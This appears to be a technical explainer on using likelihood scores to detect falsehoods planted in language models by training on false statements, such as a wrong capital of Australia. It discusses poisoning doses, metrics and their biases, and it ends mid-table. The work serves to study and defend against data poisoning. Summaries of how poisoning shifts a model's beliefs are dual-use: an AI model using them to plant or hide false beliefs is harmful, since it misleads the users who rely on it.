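Swapping two names in a reply gives a second reply with the same words and nearly always the same length. For the Australian example, the two replies could be "Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital" and "Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital".

Suppose the first words have the probabilities used so far, and the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.010 after "Canberra" and 0.002 after "Sydney". The sentence margin before the false training is then 3.11 plus the natural logarithm of 5, or 4.72 nats. The extra 1.61 nats may reflect the model's preference for the true claim, or only that people more often write the correction in that order.

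### Asking whether a statement is true

The scores so far measure how readily a model would produce an answer. Gekhman and colleagues contrast them with scores that ask the model to verify one. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and an instruction to judge whether the answer is correct, and the researcher reads off the probability of the next token being "True":

$$P(\text{True})=P(\text{“True”}\mid q,a)$$

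P(True) needs no rival answer, and the length of the answer doesn't enter the sum, because the model is scored on one short label. The researcher can also compute it separately for each city. Say that false training raises P(True) for Sydney from 0.10 to 0.65 and lowers it for Canberra only from 0.95 to 0.85. The model would then tend to accept both answers. The probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the next word can't reveal this, because they compete for the same total of 1. (Gekhman and colleagues also tried prompting models to write out a score in words, but this worked substantially worse in early experiments.)

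A model may favour the word "true" whatever the statement, however. Tian and Rizoiu remove a constant preference of this kind by asking a complementary question. They divide eight cities into two groups of four, ask whether the capital is in one group, and then ask the same about the other. For each question *q*, they compute how much the model favours "true" over "false":

$$\ell(q)=\log P(\text{true}\mid q)-\log P(\text{false}\mid q)$$

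They subtract the score for the complementary question *q*ᶜ, halve the result and convert it into a probability:

$$p=\sigma\left(\tfrac12\left[\ell(q)-\ell(q^{c})\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A simplified example shows why this works. In it, each group has one city, and the capital must be Canberra or Sydney. Before the false training, the model's preference between the cities contributes +3.11 nats to the Canberra question and −3.11 to the Sydney question. After the training, it contributes +0.32 and −0.32. The example also adds a fixed 2 nats in favour of "true" to every question.

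| | ℓ for "Is it Canberra?" | ℓ for "Is it Sydney?" | Half the difference | *p* for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.11 | −1.11 | 3.11 | 0.96 |
| After | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

After the false training, the model gives "true" a higher likelihood than "false" for both cities. A researcher who asked only about Sydney would conclude that the model had switched to the false capital, even though Canberra still scores slightly higher. Subtracting one city's score from the other's removes the 2 nats that both scores share, and halving the difference returns it to the original scale.

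The method cancels a preference only if it is the same for both questions. If the model favours "true" more strongly whenever a prompt names a famous city, half of the difference between the two preferences remains in the result. Tian and Rizoiu also warn against comparing these scores directly with their two-candidate preferences, because they sum log-probabilities for the labels but average them for the capitals.

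### What 20 samples would show

Sampling answers from the same model gives the same information, but with noise. Before the false training, the expected counts in 20 draws are 18 for Canberra, 0.8 for Sydney and 1.2 for all other answers. After the training, they are 11, 8 and 1.

Twenty draws would usually be enough to notice such a large change. Before the training, there is a 44% chance of seeing no Sydney and a 96% chance of seeing it at most twice. After the training, there is about a 96% chance of seeing it between 4 and 12 times. But that range is wide, since 4 Sydneys out of 20 suggest a probability of 0.2, while 12 suggest 0.6, which would mean that the falsehood is now the more probable answer. In about a fifth of such 20-draw sets, Sydney would outnumber Canberra even though Canberra is still more probable.

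Sampling is much worse at detecting a smaller change. Suppose the probability of Sydney rises only from 0.04 to 0.08 and that of Canberra drops from 0.90 to 0.86. The expected number of Sydney answers in 20 draws rises from 0.8 to 1.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 550 draws from each version of the model. A likelihood probe shows the margin falling from 3.11 to 2.37 nats after one pass through each version.

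The 0.74-nat fall has no sampling error, but it applies to only one prompt and one training run. A matched control is still needed to attribute the fall to the false statements.

### Why probabilities need fewer runs

Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that the advantage holds more generally. They use "model choice" for the option a model picks in one run and "model belief" for the probabilities it assigns to the options when it picks.

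The proof has to deal with the fact that models don't always answer straight away. One run may begin "The capital is" and another "Based on what I know, the answer is". Sun and Zhang therefore look for the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. At the pivot, they divide the probability of each option *j* by the total for all the options:

$$b(j)=\frac{P_\tau(j)}{\sum_{k}P_\tau(k)}$$

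Here τ is the position of the pivot, not the temperature. After the false training, *b* for Sydney is 0.42 if the model answers immediately and the options are Canberra and Sydney, the same as the two-candidate preference.

Given the words before the pivot, *b* is exactly the probability that the run ends in Sydney. Its average over all the openings the model might write is therefore the overall rate at which the model answers Sydney. With enough runs, the average of *b* and the share of sampled answers that are Sydney both converge to this rate.

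The probabilities get there with less noise. The variance of a sampled choice, coded as 1 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra, splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{choice})=\operatorname{Var}(b)+\mathbb E\left[b(1-b)\right]$$

Var(*b*) comes from differences between the openings. The other term comes from the random draw at the pivot, and reading the probability instead of sampling removes it. Since that term is never negative, the probability-based estimate never has higher variance than the sampled one.

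The number of runs this saves depends on how the model answers. If the model names the city immediately, *b* is 0.42 in every run, so one reading is enough, whereas 20 sampled choices leave a standard error of 0.11. If the model first uses one of two equally likely openings, and *b* is 0.32 after one and 0.52 after the other, the variance of *b* is 0.01. The variance of the sampled choice is about 0.24, so sampling needs about 24 times as many runs as reading *b* for the same precision.

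If the model reasons at length and reaches a conclusion before the pivot, *b* will be close to 0 or 1 in each run. The draw at the pivot then adds almost no noise, so reading the probability has almost no advantage over sampling the answer. This is a serious limitation for reasoning models, particularly because Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reverses a conclusion it reaches early in its reasoning. Sun and Zhang add that the provider may hide the reasoning, and that the pivot is hard to locate when a model writes out its comparison of several options.

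The proof also rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and use the same prompt and settings.
- The options are mutually exclusive and fixed in advance.
- The text contains a pivot that settles the choice.
- The model samples at a temperature of 1 from its full vocabulary.

The temperature affects the average of *b* across runs because it changes how often each opening appears, even though *b* itself comes from the model's unmodified probabilities.

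Sun and Zhang measured the saving in practice by asking GPT-4o to choose Pampers nappies, Huggies or neither. They held Huggies at 30 cents each, varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, and ran each of the 16 prices 1,000 times to estimate how strongly price affected the choice. To be 95% sure of coming within 10% of the full-data estimate, they needed 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with sampled choices. To come within 5%, they needed 16 and 383. With the newer GPT-5.2, the saving was smaller, about sixfold.

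They also asked the model to state its own choice probabilities, but its answers differed markedly from the rates at which it chose each option.

These results concern probabilities in text that the model wrote itself. A likelihood probe instead supplies the wording before the answer, which the model might rarely write on its own. The probe gives the exact probability of the answer after that wording, but this may not match how often users would see the false answer.

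### Which models a researcher can score

Researchers can do all of these calculations with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, because they can read every logit. Tian and Rizoiu used eight such models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, and Churina and colleagues used four from the Qwen2.5 family. Open-weight models are often the natural choice for experiments on planted falsehoods, which require training the model anyway.

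A researcher testing a hosted model can use only the probabilities that the provider's API returns. At best, the API returns a log-probability for every token of a supplied text. A more limited API returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a short list of alternatives at each position. Sun and Zhang used a list of 20, the most OpenAI allowed at the time. If the model begins its answer with the name of a city, such a list would include both Canberra at 0.90 and Sydney at 0.04. But if a false answer is too improbable to make the list, the researcher learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. Early traces of a falsehood are likely to be too improbable to make the list.

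In late 2026, OpenAI's most capable models don't offer even the short list. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows log-probabilities only when a developer turns reasoning off by setting its effort to "none", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities from requests at any other setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Sol also rejects it, as does GPT-6.2 Astra, the model the guide recommends for most reasoning work.

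Documented support may also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer got log-probabilities for the tokens that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 generated, but got server errors when requesting two or more alternative tokens. Another developer later found that requesting 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. A likelihood probe needs these alternatives because the false answer is usually not the token the model generates.

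Google has also moved away from providing log-probabilities. In the Google developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. The reply was that this was intended, and that the 3.x models no longer return them.

Outside researchers checking one of these closed models for a false belief therefore have to sample its answers, and they may not control the sampling settings. A developer in the OpenAI thread recalled that the interface had once rejected any top-p limit other than 0.98, and suspected that it might still be applying that limit silently. Under that limit, a model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.985 and Sydney 0.01 would never answer "Sydney".

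## How length, wording and the choice of alternatives distort likelihood scores

Comparing two answers by their likelihoods can be unfair even with full access to a model's probabilities. The gap between the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" as Australia's capital reflects what the model learned from its training text. But it also depends on how many tokens each name takes, how else the model could word the answer, which wrong answer the researcher picked and how the prompt presents the question.

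### Length

The summed log-probability penalizes long answers, and the per-token mean is meant to offset this, so the two scores can rank answers differently. If the true answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and the false one has two with a probability of 0.5 each, the sum favors the false answer, whose total probability is 0.25 against about 0.13, while the mean favors the true one.

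| | Summed log-probability | Per-token mean |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, four tokens at 0.6 | −2.04 | −0.51 |
| False answer, two tokens at 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.69 |

Summing the token log-probabilities puts the false answer ahead by 0.66 nats, while averaging them puts the true answer ahead by 0.18. Summing doesn't make answers of different lengths comparable, although Churina and colleagues write that it does. The mistake probably matters little for their results, since most of their answers were single tokens.

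The mean is also biased, because the later tokens of an answer are often easy to predict. Once a model has written "Can" in reply to a question about Australia, "berra" is almost certain, and that second token raises the average. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern in whole responses, where average log-probability rises steadily from the first tokens to the last. The mean also depends on how a tokenizer splits words. In *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer splits "only" into "on" and "ly" but keeps "even" whole, so comparing means would favour one of the two words for reasons unrelated to grammar or fact.

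Their experiments show how far this can mislead. One test asks whether a model prefers sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" to the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore". The researchers trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with the sentences that showed this pattern filtered out. With 1.3 billion tokens of training text, the two models chose the grammatical sentence this often:

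| | Sum | Per-token mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 73% | 95% |
| Pattern filtered out | 46% | 87% |

The mean token log-probability favours the grammatical sentence because it is longer, so the filtered model appears to have learned a rule that the researchers tried to keep from it. The sum favours the shorter sentence, so it probably understates what the full model learned.

Dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its number of characters or bytes removes the dependence on the tokenizer. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. They looked for scores that rise steadily during training, are well above chance and rank models consistently. Dividing by characters did better in only 55% of its comparisons with the alternatives. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found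 that dividing by characters was often better than the per-token mean on two commonsense benchmarks, but not in every setting.

Dividing by length worked less well in other tests. On one of those benchmarks, HellaSwag, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores still correlated with length after division by bytes. On some Italian tasks in *Evalita-LLM* (2025), dividing by bytes unexpectedly lowered accuracy for most models. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested division by token length on models that answer questions about images. It helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, with little or no gain on average.

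The reliable fix is to choose true and false answers with the same number of tokens. Where that isn't possible, the change in the margin is usually safer to use than the margin itself, because the answers have the same lengths before and after the false training. With "Canberra" as two tokens and "Sydney" as one, the margin after training was almost twice as large when token log-probabilities were averaged as when they were summed. But the margin's fall from before training differed by only about a tenth between the two methods, at 2.79 nats for the sum and 2.55 for the mean.

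### Wording

A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including other ways of saying the same thing, whereas a person choosing from a list considers only the options on it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but much of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option, so the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle".

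The same problem affects factual questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition can't have changed the winner if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the Australian example after false training, Canberra has 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and everything else 0.05. The gap is 0.15, so Canberra stays ahead even if every other string is a way of saying Sydney. But the log-probability margin could be anywhere from 0.20 nats, if all the remaining probability belongs to Sydney, to 0.41 nats, if it all belongs to Canberra.

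Base models, which have had only pretraining, often give far more probability to words outside the listed alternatives than chat models do. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag of two colours, and measured the total probability on the two colour words. The average was between 30% and 54% for eight open-weight base models, and between 54% and 100% for the chat versions of the same models. A chat model may therefore easily pass a check on this total that its base version fails.

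#### Adding up the variants

The direct remedy is to list the variants of each answer and add their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid x)$$

*V* is the set of variants. Lovering and colleagues sum the probabilities of four variants for each colour: "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, which tokenizers treat as different tokens. Longer answers also need paraphrases, which can overlap. The probability of "United States" already includes every continuation that begins with those words, such as "United States of America", so adding the two counts the longer one twice. Scoring each variant together with the punctuation or end marker that follows it avoids the double counting.

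The lists of phrasings also have to be equally thorough for both answers. Listing six phrasings of the true answer but only one of the false answer would bias the margin towards the true one. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, avoids most of the problem by asking for a number on a rating scale, which leaves few ways to phrase the answer, and by keeping spaces and formatting consistent.

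#### Correcting for common strings

Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which needs no list. It subtracts the log-probability that an answer has after a generic prompt of the same kind:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a)=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid x_{\text{generic}})$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so an answer no longer scores lower just because its wording is rare. Suppose that after the words "The capital is", with no country named, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 and "Canberra" 0.01. Correcting for these probabilities adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to Canberra's margin over Sydney, which rises from 0.32 to 1.01 nats.

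Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI had the best or joint-best accuracy on between 63% and 87% of the test sets. It could also do much worse than the uncorrected scores, as these results for the largest GPT-3 show:

| Test set | Sum | Per-token mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
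| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that wrong endings in HellaSwag are often odd in themselves, and that correct answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases. If so, how common a string is helps identify the right answer, and PMI discards that information. More recently, Qian and colleagues found that PMI won only 18% of comparisons on whether scores rise steadily with training.

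In a test for a planted falsehood, the PMI correction can hide the effect of the false training. Training on statements that Sydney is the capital of Australia may also make "Sydney" more likely after a generic prompt such as "The capital is". If its probability rose tenfold after both the generic prompt and the actual question, Sydney's PMI wouldn't change. Taking the generic probabilities from the model before the false training avoids this. The correction then shifts the margin between answers by the same amount before and after training, so it can affect which answer scores higher but not how much the margin changes.

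#### Scoring the same words twice

Another way to avoid the problem is to put each competing answer in the prompt and score the same continuation every time. Holtzman and colleagues tried this with explanations for why a bar closed. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two explanations are equally good. When the researchers put the time first and scored "the bar closed", the log-probability was about −12 for both times.

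A test for the false belief that Sydney is Australia's capital could compare the probability of "Australia" after "Canberra is the capital of" and after "Sydney is the capital of". The scored word is the same in both cases, so length and wording no longer matter. But Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so "New South Wales" takes probability from "Australia" only after the Sydney prompt.

### The choice of false alternative

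A true answer will score much higher than an absurd alternative, whatever the model has learned. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) sets out rules for choosing better alternatives. For a capital, the alternatives include the country's largest other cities, the capitals of its neighbours and cities that people commonly mistake for the capital. For the languages a person speaks, the rules exclude every language that the person might speak, since an alternative that happens to be true would spoil the test.

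Even a comparison with a plausible alternative can mislead when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each of five false answers 0.1. The true answer is five times as likely as each false one, a margin of 1.61 nats, so it scores higher in every pairwise test. But the false answers have a combined probability of 0.5, so overall the model gives truth and error equal probability.

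Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how much this inflates pairwise results. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A program generated the errors, so he could list every wrong solution it might have produced for a problem, 12 on average. He then compared the correct solution with all of them at once:

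$$S=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c\mid x)+\sum_{e\in E}P(e\mid x)}$$

Here *S* is the share, *x* the problem, *c* the correct solution and *E* the full list of wrong ones.

Each problem in the training text came with one correct solution and one wrong one, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in that text would score 0.5, however many errors were possible. This null, the score that indicates no preference, depends on the training text. When Krestnikov included four errors for every correct solution, the null fell to 0.2, so a score of 0.36 was evidence of a preference for the truth.

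He also scored the same models with two pairwise measures. The first computes the share against only the error that appeared in the training text. The second, pair accuracy, is how often the correct solution has a higher per-token mean than that error.

| Parameters | Share against all errors | Share against one error | Pair accuracy | Share against all errors, model trained without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
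| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 99.7% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution scores 9 points above the null when the score includes every error. When the score includes only one error, the solution is 27.6 points above the null, and pair accuracy is 37.4 points above. The pairwise measures therefore exaggerate the preference three- to fourfold. Some of the preference is real, because a second corpus with a different error generator gave a share of 59.4%.

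#### One false rule or two

In a further experiment that isolates the cause, Krestnikov replaced the random errors with wrong rules, such as multiplying out a bracket incorrectly in the same way every time. With one false rule per type of problem, the 3.5-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 47.0%. With two rules, assigned to problems at random, pair accuracy rose to 79.1%, while the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had split the probability of the errors between two wrong solutions, so the correct solution was compared with a less likely alternative.

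In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov treated this jump as his main evidence that models prefer truths because truths are easier to compress. He withdrew the argument after computing the share. The same mistake is possible in any study that compares a single consistent falsehood with various errors.

#### The leak in small models

The last column of the table comes from a calibration on related arithmetic problems. Krestnikov trained models on text with no errors, so they should have assigned 100% of the counted probability to correct solutions. The largest model came within 0.3 percentage points of that. The smallest assigned over a third to wrong solutions it had never seen, because it hadn't learned the arithmetic well.

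This leak lowers the share, so the 18.6% in the first row doesn't show that the smallest model favours errors. The leak could even be hiding a weak preference for the truth. A share above the null is good evidence that a model favours the truth, but a lower share may only reflect a lack of skill.

The same caution applies to some larger models. For models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov made the error depend on a visible digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. The correct solution's share of the probability fell to between 43% and 45% when compared with all the errors. But at 474 million parameters, it was still 65% when compared with only the error that the digit selected. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether these models had shifted towards the false pattern or become less confident in the correct solution.

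#### What this means for planted falsehoods

Planted falsehoods are usually consistent. If every false statement names Berlin as the capital of France, the falsehood has one main form, and a pairwise test isn't inflated in this way. Krestnikov's results for a single consistent rule are therefore the closest to this case. The share of the correct solution ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four sizes in the table, which looks like a slight preference for the false rule. But the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%, close to no preference at all. (A consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication was an exception, with the truth at 55.6% in the largest model.)

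The summed share requires a closed list of wrong answers, which researchers can draw up for capitals or atomic numbers but rarely for ordinary prose. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs in which one name had been swapped, with about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained on unaltered text assigned the correct name only 5.6% of the total likelihood.

For capitals, adding more candidate answers may change the result little when a model has been trained heavily on false statements. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements per country. The false capital always scored higher than the true one when those were the only two candidates, and it scored highest among eight candidates 94.5% of the time.

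### Prompt format and examples

The layout of the question can alter a likelihood score as much as the choice of formula. Qian and colleagues describe three layouts in common use:

| Layout | What the prompt contains | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question alone | The text of each answer |
| Multiple choice | The question and lettered options | The letters |
| Hybrid | The question and unlettered options | The text of each answer |

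Scoring letters removes the effects of length and wording, since every answer is a single short label. But the model must be able to use the labels, and small models often can't. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, the cloze layout gave a steadier signal during training in 76% of comparisons, and multiple choice did in 20%. With three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. A layout that gives a steadier signal can still be biased.

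Listing the options also introduces an order effect. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often favoured the first of two colours in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B the second, regardless of how many marbles of each colour were in the bag. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference, but the probabilities can still be extreme. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, so a large margin between listed options can result from a very small difference in the evidence.

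Few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question, show a model what form the answer should take. Five examples beat none in 70% of comparisons in the smaller models that Qian and colleagues tested. In a false-belief test, the trained model and its matched control should get the same examples. The examples should also avoid the planted claims, because one that states the true capital, for instance, could give the model the answer being tested.

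Small changes in wording also affect the scores. Tian and Rizoiu scored each capital after five openings, such as a simple statement and a geography note. After 500 false statements per country, the false capital scored higher overall in 54.5% of cases, but it did so with all five openings in only 30.3%. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on a task that asks whether a film review is positive. The largest GPT-3 averaged 72.5% on the summed score, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between prompts. A single prompt could easily lead to a different conclusion from the average.

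Together, choices like these can reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, in two reasonable ways. One used the cloze layout, log-probabilities not divided by length, and the share of correct choices. The other used multiple choice, log-probabilities divided by the number of characters, and the probability of the correct answer. The order of the models was largely reversed between the two rankings, and the top model in one came last in the other. The setups also differed in how they averaged over tasks, so the layout may not be the only cause.

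### Matching the score to the question

A researcher who fixes the question first can choose a score with distortions that matter less for that question.

| Question | Suitable score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Has false training moved the model from one named answer towards another? | Change in the summed margin, compared with a matched control | Use answers with the same number of tokens, or report the mean as well |
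| Does the model favour the truth over falsehoods in general? | Share against all listed errors | Work out the null from the training text, and calibrate on a model trained without errors |
| How much probability does the false answer have, however the model phrases it? | Sum over variants, without dividing by a rival's probability | List variants of both answers equally thoroughly |
| Does naming the country make this city more likely than it would be anyway? | PMI | Take the generic probabilities from the model before false training |
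| Which listed option does the model pick? | Probability of each letter | Check that the model can use letters, and average over orders |

For most experiments on a planted falsehood, the best starting point is the change in the summed margin, averaged over several prompts. It needs only two answers, and any bias that is the same in both models cancels out. The share is a better choice when the false training text contradicts itself, as text scraped from the web often does.

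Researchers could also make their results easier to compare by publishing the summed log-probability and token count of every answer they score. Readers could then compute the per-token mean, the margin or the two-candidate share and check whether the conclusion holds under each measure.

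## Shifts in preference that leave the top answer unchanged

A test that marks a model right or wrong uses only the sign of the margin. If *m* is the margin, the mark is

$$c=\mathbf 1[m>0]$$

which equals 1 when the true answer is ahead and 0 when it isn't. Suppose false training lowers the margin from 10 nats to 8, then to 3, then to 0.1. The model passes every time. If the margin falls by another 0.2 nats, the model fails, although that was the smallest change of the four. Greedy answers have the same weakness.

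A researcher who records the likelihood margin between the true and false answers can see a falsehood becoming more likely while the model still answers correctly. How useful this is depends on how far the margin moves before the answer changes. Several experiments with planted falsehoods help to estimate this.

### Facts that pass with almost no margin left

The most detailed measurements come from the false-capital experiments that Tian and Rizoiu published in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on short sentences naming capitals. The basic text had 465 true statements for each of 43 countries. For 11 of the countries, they added sentences naming a false capital. They used doses, meaning the number of false sentences added per country, of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 for the smaller model and 500 and 1,000 for the larger. All the sentences followed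 five templates, and each model was trained on the whole text three times. Matched controls got the same number of extra sentences, but with the true capital.

These doses are heavy, with false sentences making up about 21% of the training tokens at a dose of 500 and 35% at 1,000. But the true statements stayed in the text, so at a dose of 500 it contained nearly as many true sentences about each target country as false ones.

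Three training runs with 11 countries each gave 33 cases per model size. At a dose of 500, the true capital still scored higher in 15 of them, and the false capital in the other 18. The table gives the margins for the smaller model, in nats per token, with the false capital's two-candidate preference calculated from each. (Tian and Rizoiu subtract in the other order, so their published figures have the opposite signs.)

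| | Margin at the start | Margin after false training | False capital's share at the start | False capital's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts that passed | 18.4 | 0.15 | 1 in 100 million | 46% |
| 18 facts that failed | 16.4 | −0.30 | 1 in 13 million | 57% |

The margin fell by 18.25 nats for the facts that passed and by 16.70 nats for the facts that failed. The passing facts kept a positive margin because they had started 2 nats higher. The two groups' final margins are less than half a nat apart, but a pass-or-fail mark puts the groups in opposite categories and doesn't show that the passing facts lost 99% of their margin.

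The shares in the table were calculated from each group's overall margin. Averaging the shares of individual facts would give different numbers. In a parallel set of runs with the same recipe, the false capital's average share in the smaller model's truthful controls was between 5% and 9%, far above one in 100 million. A few facts with small or negative margins probably account for most of that average.

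The final margins are close to what the training text alone would produce. A model that reproduced the text's ratio of 500 false sentences to 465 true ones would favour the false capital by ln(500/465), or 0.07 nats. The final margins in the table favour it by an average of 0.10 nats, weighted by the number of facts in each group. The comparison is rough, because these scores are per-token means and some capitals take several tokens, but it suggests that a dose of 500 brought the model almost to a tie and that small differences between facts then determined which ones passed.

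Rounding can matter at a margin of 0.15. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding two logits in that range can change the difference between them by up to 0.125.

For the passing facts, the near-tie was a good warning, since at a dose of 1,000 the false capital scored higher in every case.

### What the mark misses at low and high doses

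In the parallel runs, the false capital's average share in the smaller model rose from 17% at a dose of 100 to 61% at a dose of 1,000. These shares are again fairly close to the 18% and 68% expected if the model reproduced the proportions in the text. In the larger model, the average share rose from 43% at a dose of 500 to 57% at 1,000.

The 17% share at the lowest dose is two to three times the controls' share. A pass-or-fail test would still have marked most of these facts as correct, because at most about a third of them can have shares above 50% when the average is 17%.

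At the highest dose, a pass-or-fail test exaggerates the effect instead. The false capital's average share was only 61%, but it scored 100% on the test, which could be mistaken for complete replacement.

A model also gets the same failing mark whether it prefers the false answer slightly or strongly. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The true answer's margin over the false one was 7.9 nats with truthful training and −3.2 with false training, which gives the false answer a share of 96%. The failing capitals get the same mark with a false-answer share of 57%.

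#### No false answers on 55 prompts

Written answers can miss a large shift too. In another run, Tian and Rizoiu used only 999 false sentences in total and then put 55 prompts to each model. Neither model named a false capital in any of its answers. But compared with truthful training, the probability of the false answer's first token had risen from 0.66% to 12.79% in the smaller model and from 0.005% to 13.53% in the larger one. These are increases of 3.0 and 7.9 nats. Drawing one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1 would have started about seven of the 55 answers with that token. (This run used a different corpus and number of training updates, so its results don't belong on the same dose curve.)

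The larger model's false answers became about 2,700 times as probable, but a single-answer test would have shown no effect.

#### After correction

Training a model on the truth can restore its correct answers but leave it preferring them by a smaller margin than before. Tian and Rizoiu took 1.5-billion-parameter models already trained on 1,000 false sentences per country and trained them further on true ones. They gave the same correction to models with no false training. Both groups then preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons.

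| | Comparisons won by the truth | Median margin, range across three runs | False capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False training, then correction | 98.8% | 4.5 to 5.1 | about 1% |
| Truthful training, then correction | 98.8% | 12.9 to 16.8 | below 3 in a million |

After the correction, the margins still differ by at least 7.8 nats, although the first column of results shows no remaining effect of the false text. This doesn't establish that such differences matter in use, but Tian and Rizoiu found that choices in a guessing game changed for some facts that passed the direct test.

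### Sudden flips or steady drift

Churina and colleagues varied the proportion of false text instead of the number of false sentences. They chose a varied set of 52 from their 212 entities and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for about 12,000 steps. They classified the models' answers as correct, poisoned (matching the falsehood) or ambiguous.

| Share of training statements that were false | Poisoned answers |
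|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text, but in the detailed results the rate for the 50% condition was about half that.

Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the additional poisoned answers mainly replaced correct ones. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false text replaced facts rather than making the models more uncertain. But a model can be highly uncertain between two answers and still write the same one clearly every time. Under greedy decoding, a margin of 0.1 nats is enough for this. A steady rate of ambiguous answers is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty between the truth and the falsehood, and the size of the margins would be better.

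They also report that across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then switched quickly to the falsehood. They infer that false associations stay latent until exposure reaches a critical level. However, the curves behind this finding plot the rate of wrong preferences, which can jump even when the margins change gradually.

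Suppose that a large set of facts starts with an average margin of 4 nats and a standard deviation of 1, and that every margin falls by exactly 1 nat between checkpoints. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Checkpoint | Average margin | Facts marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −1 | 84% |
| 6 | −2 | 98% |
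| 7 | −3 | 99.9% |

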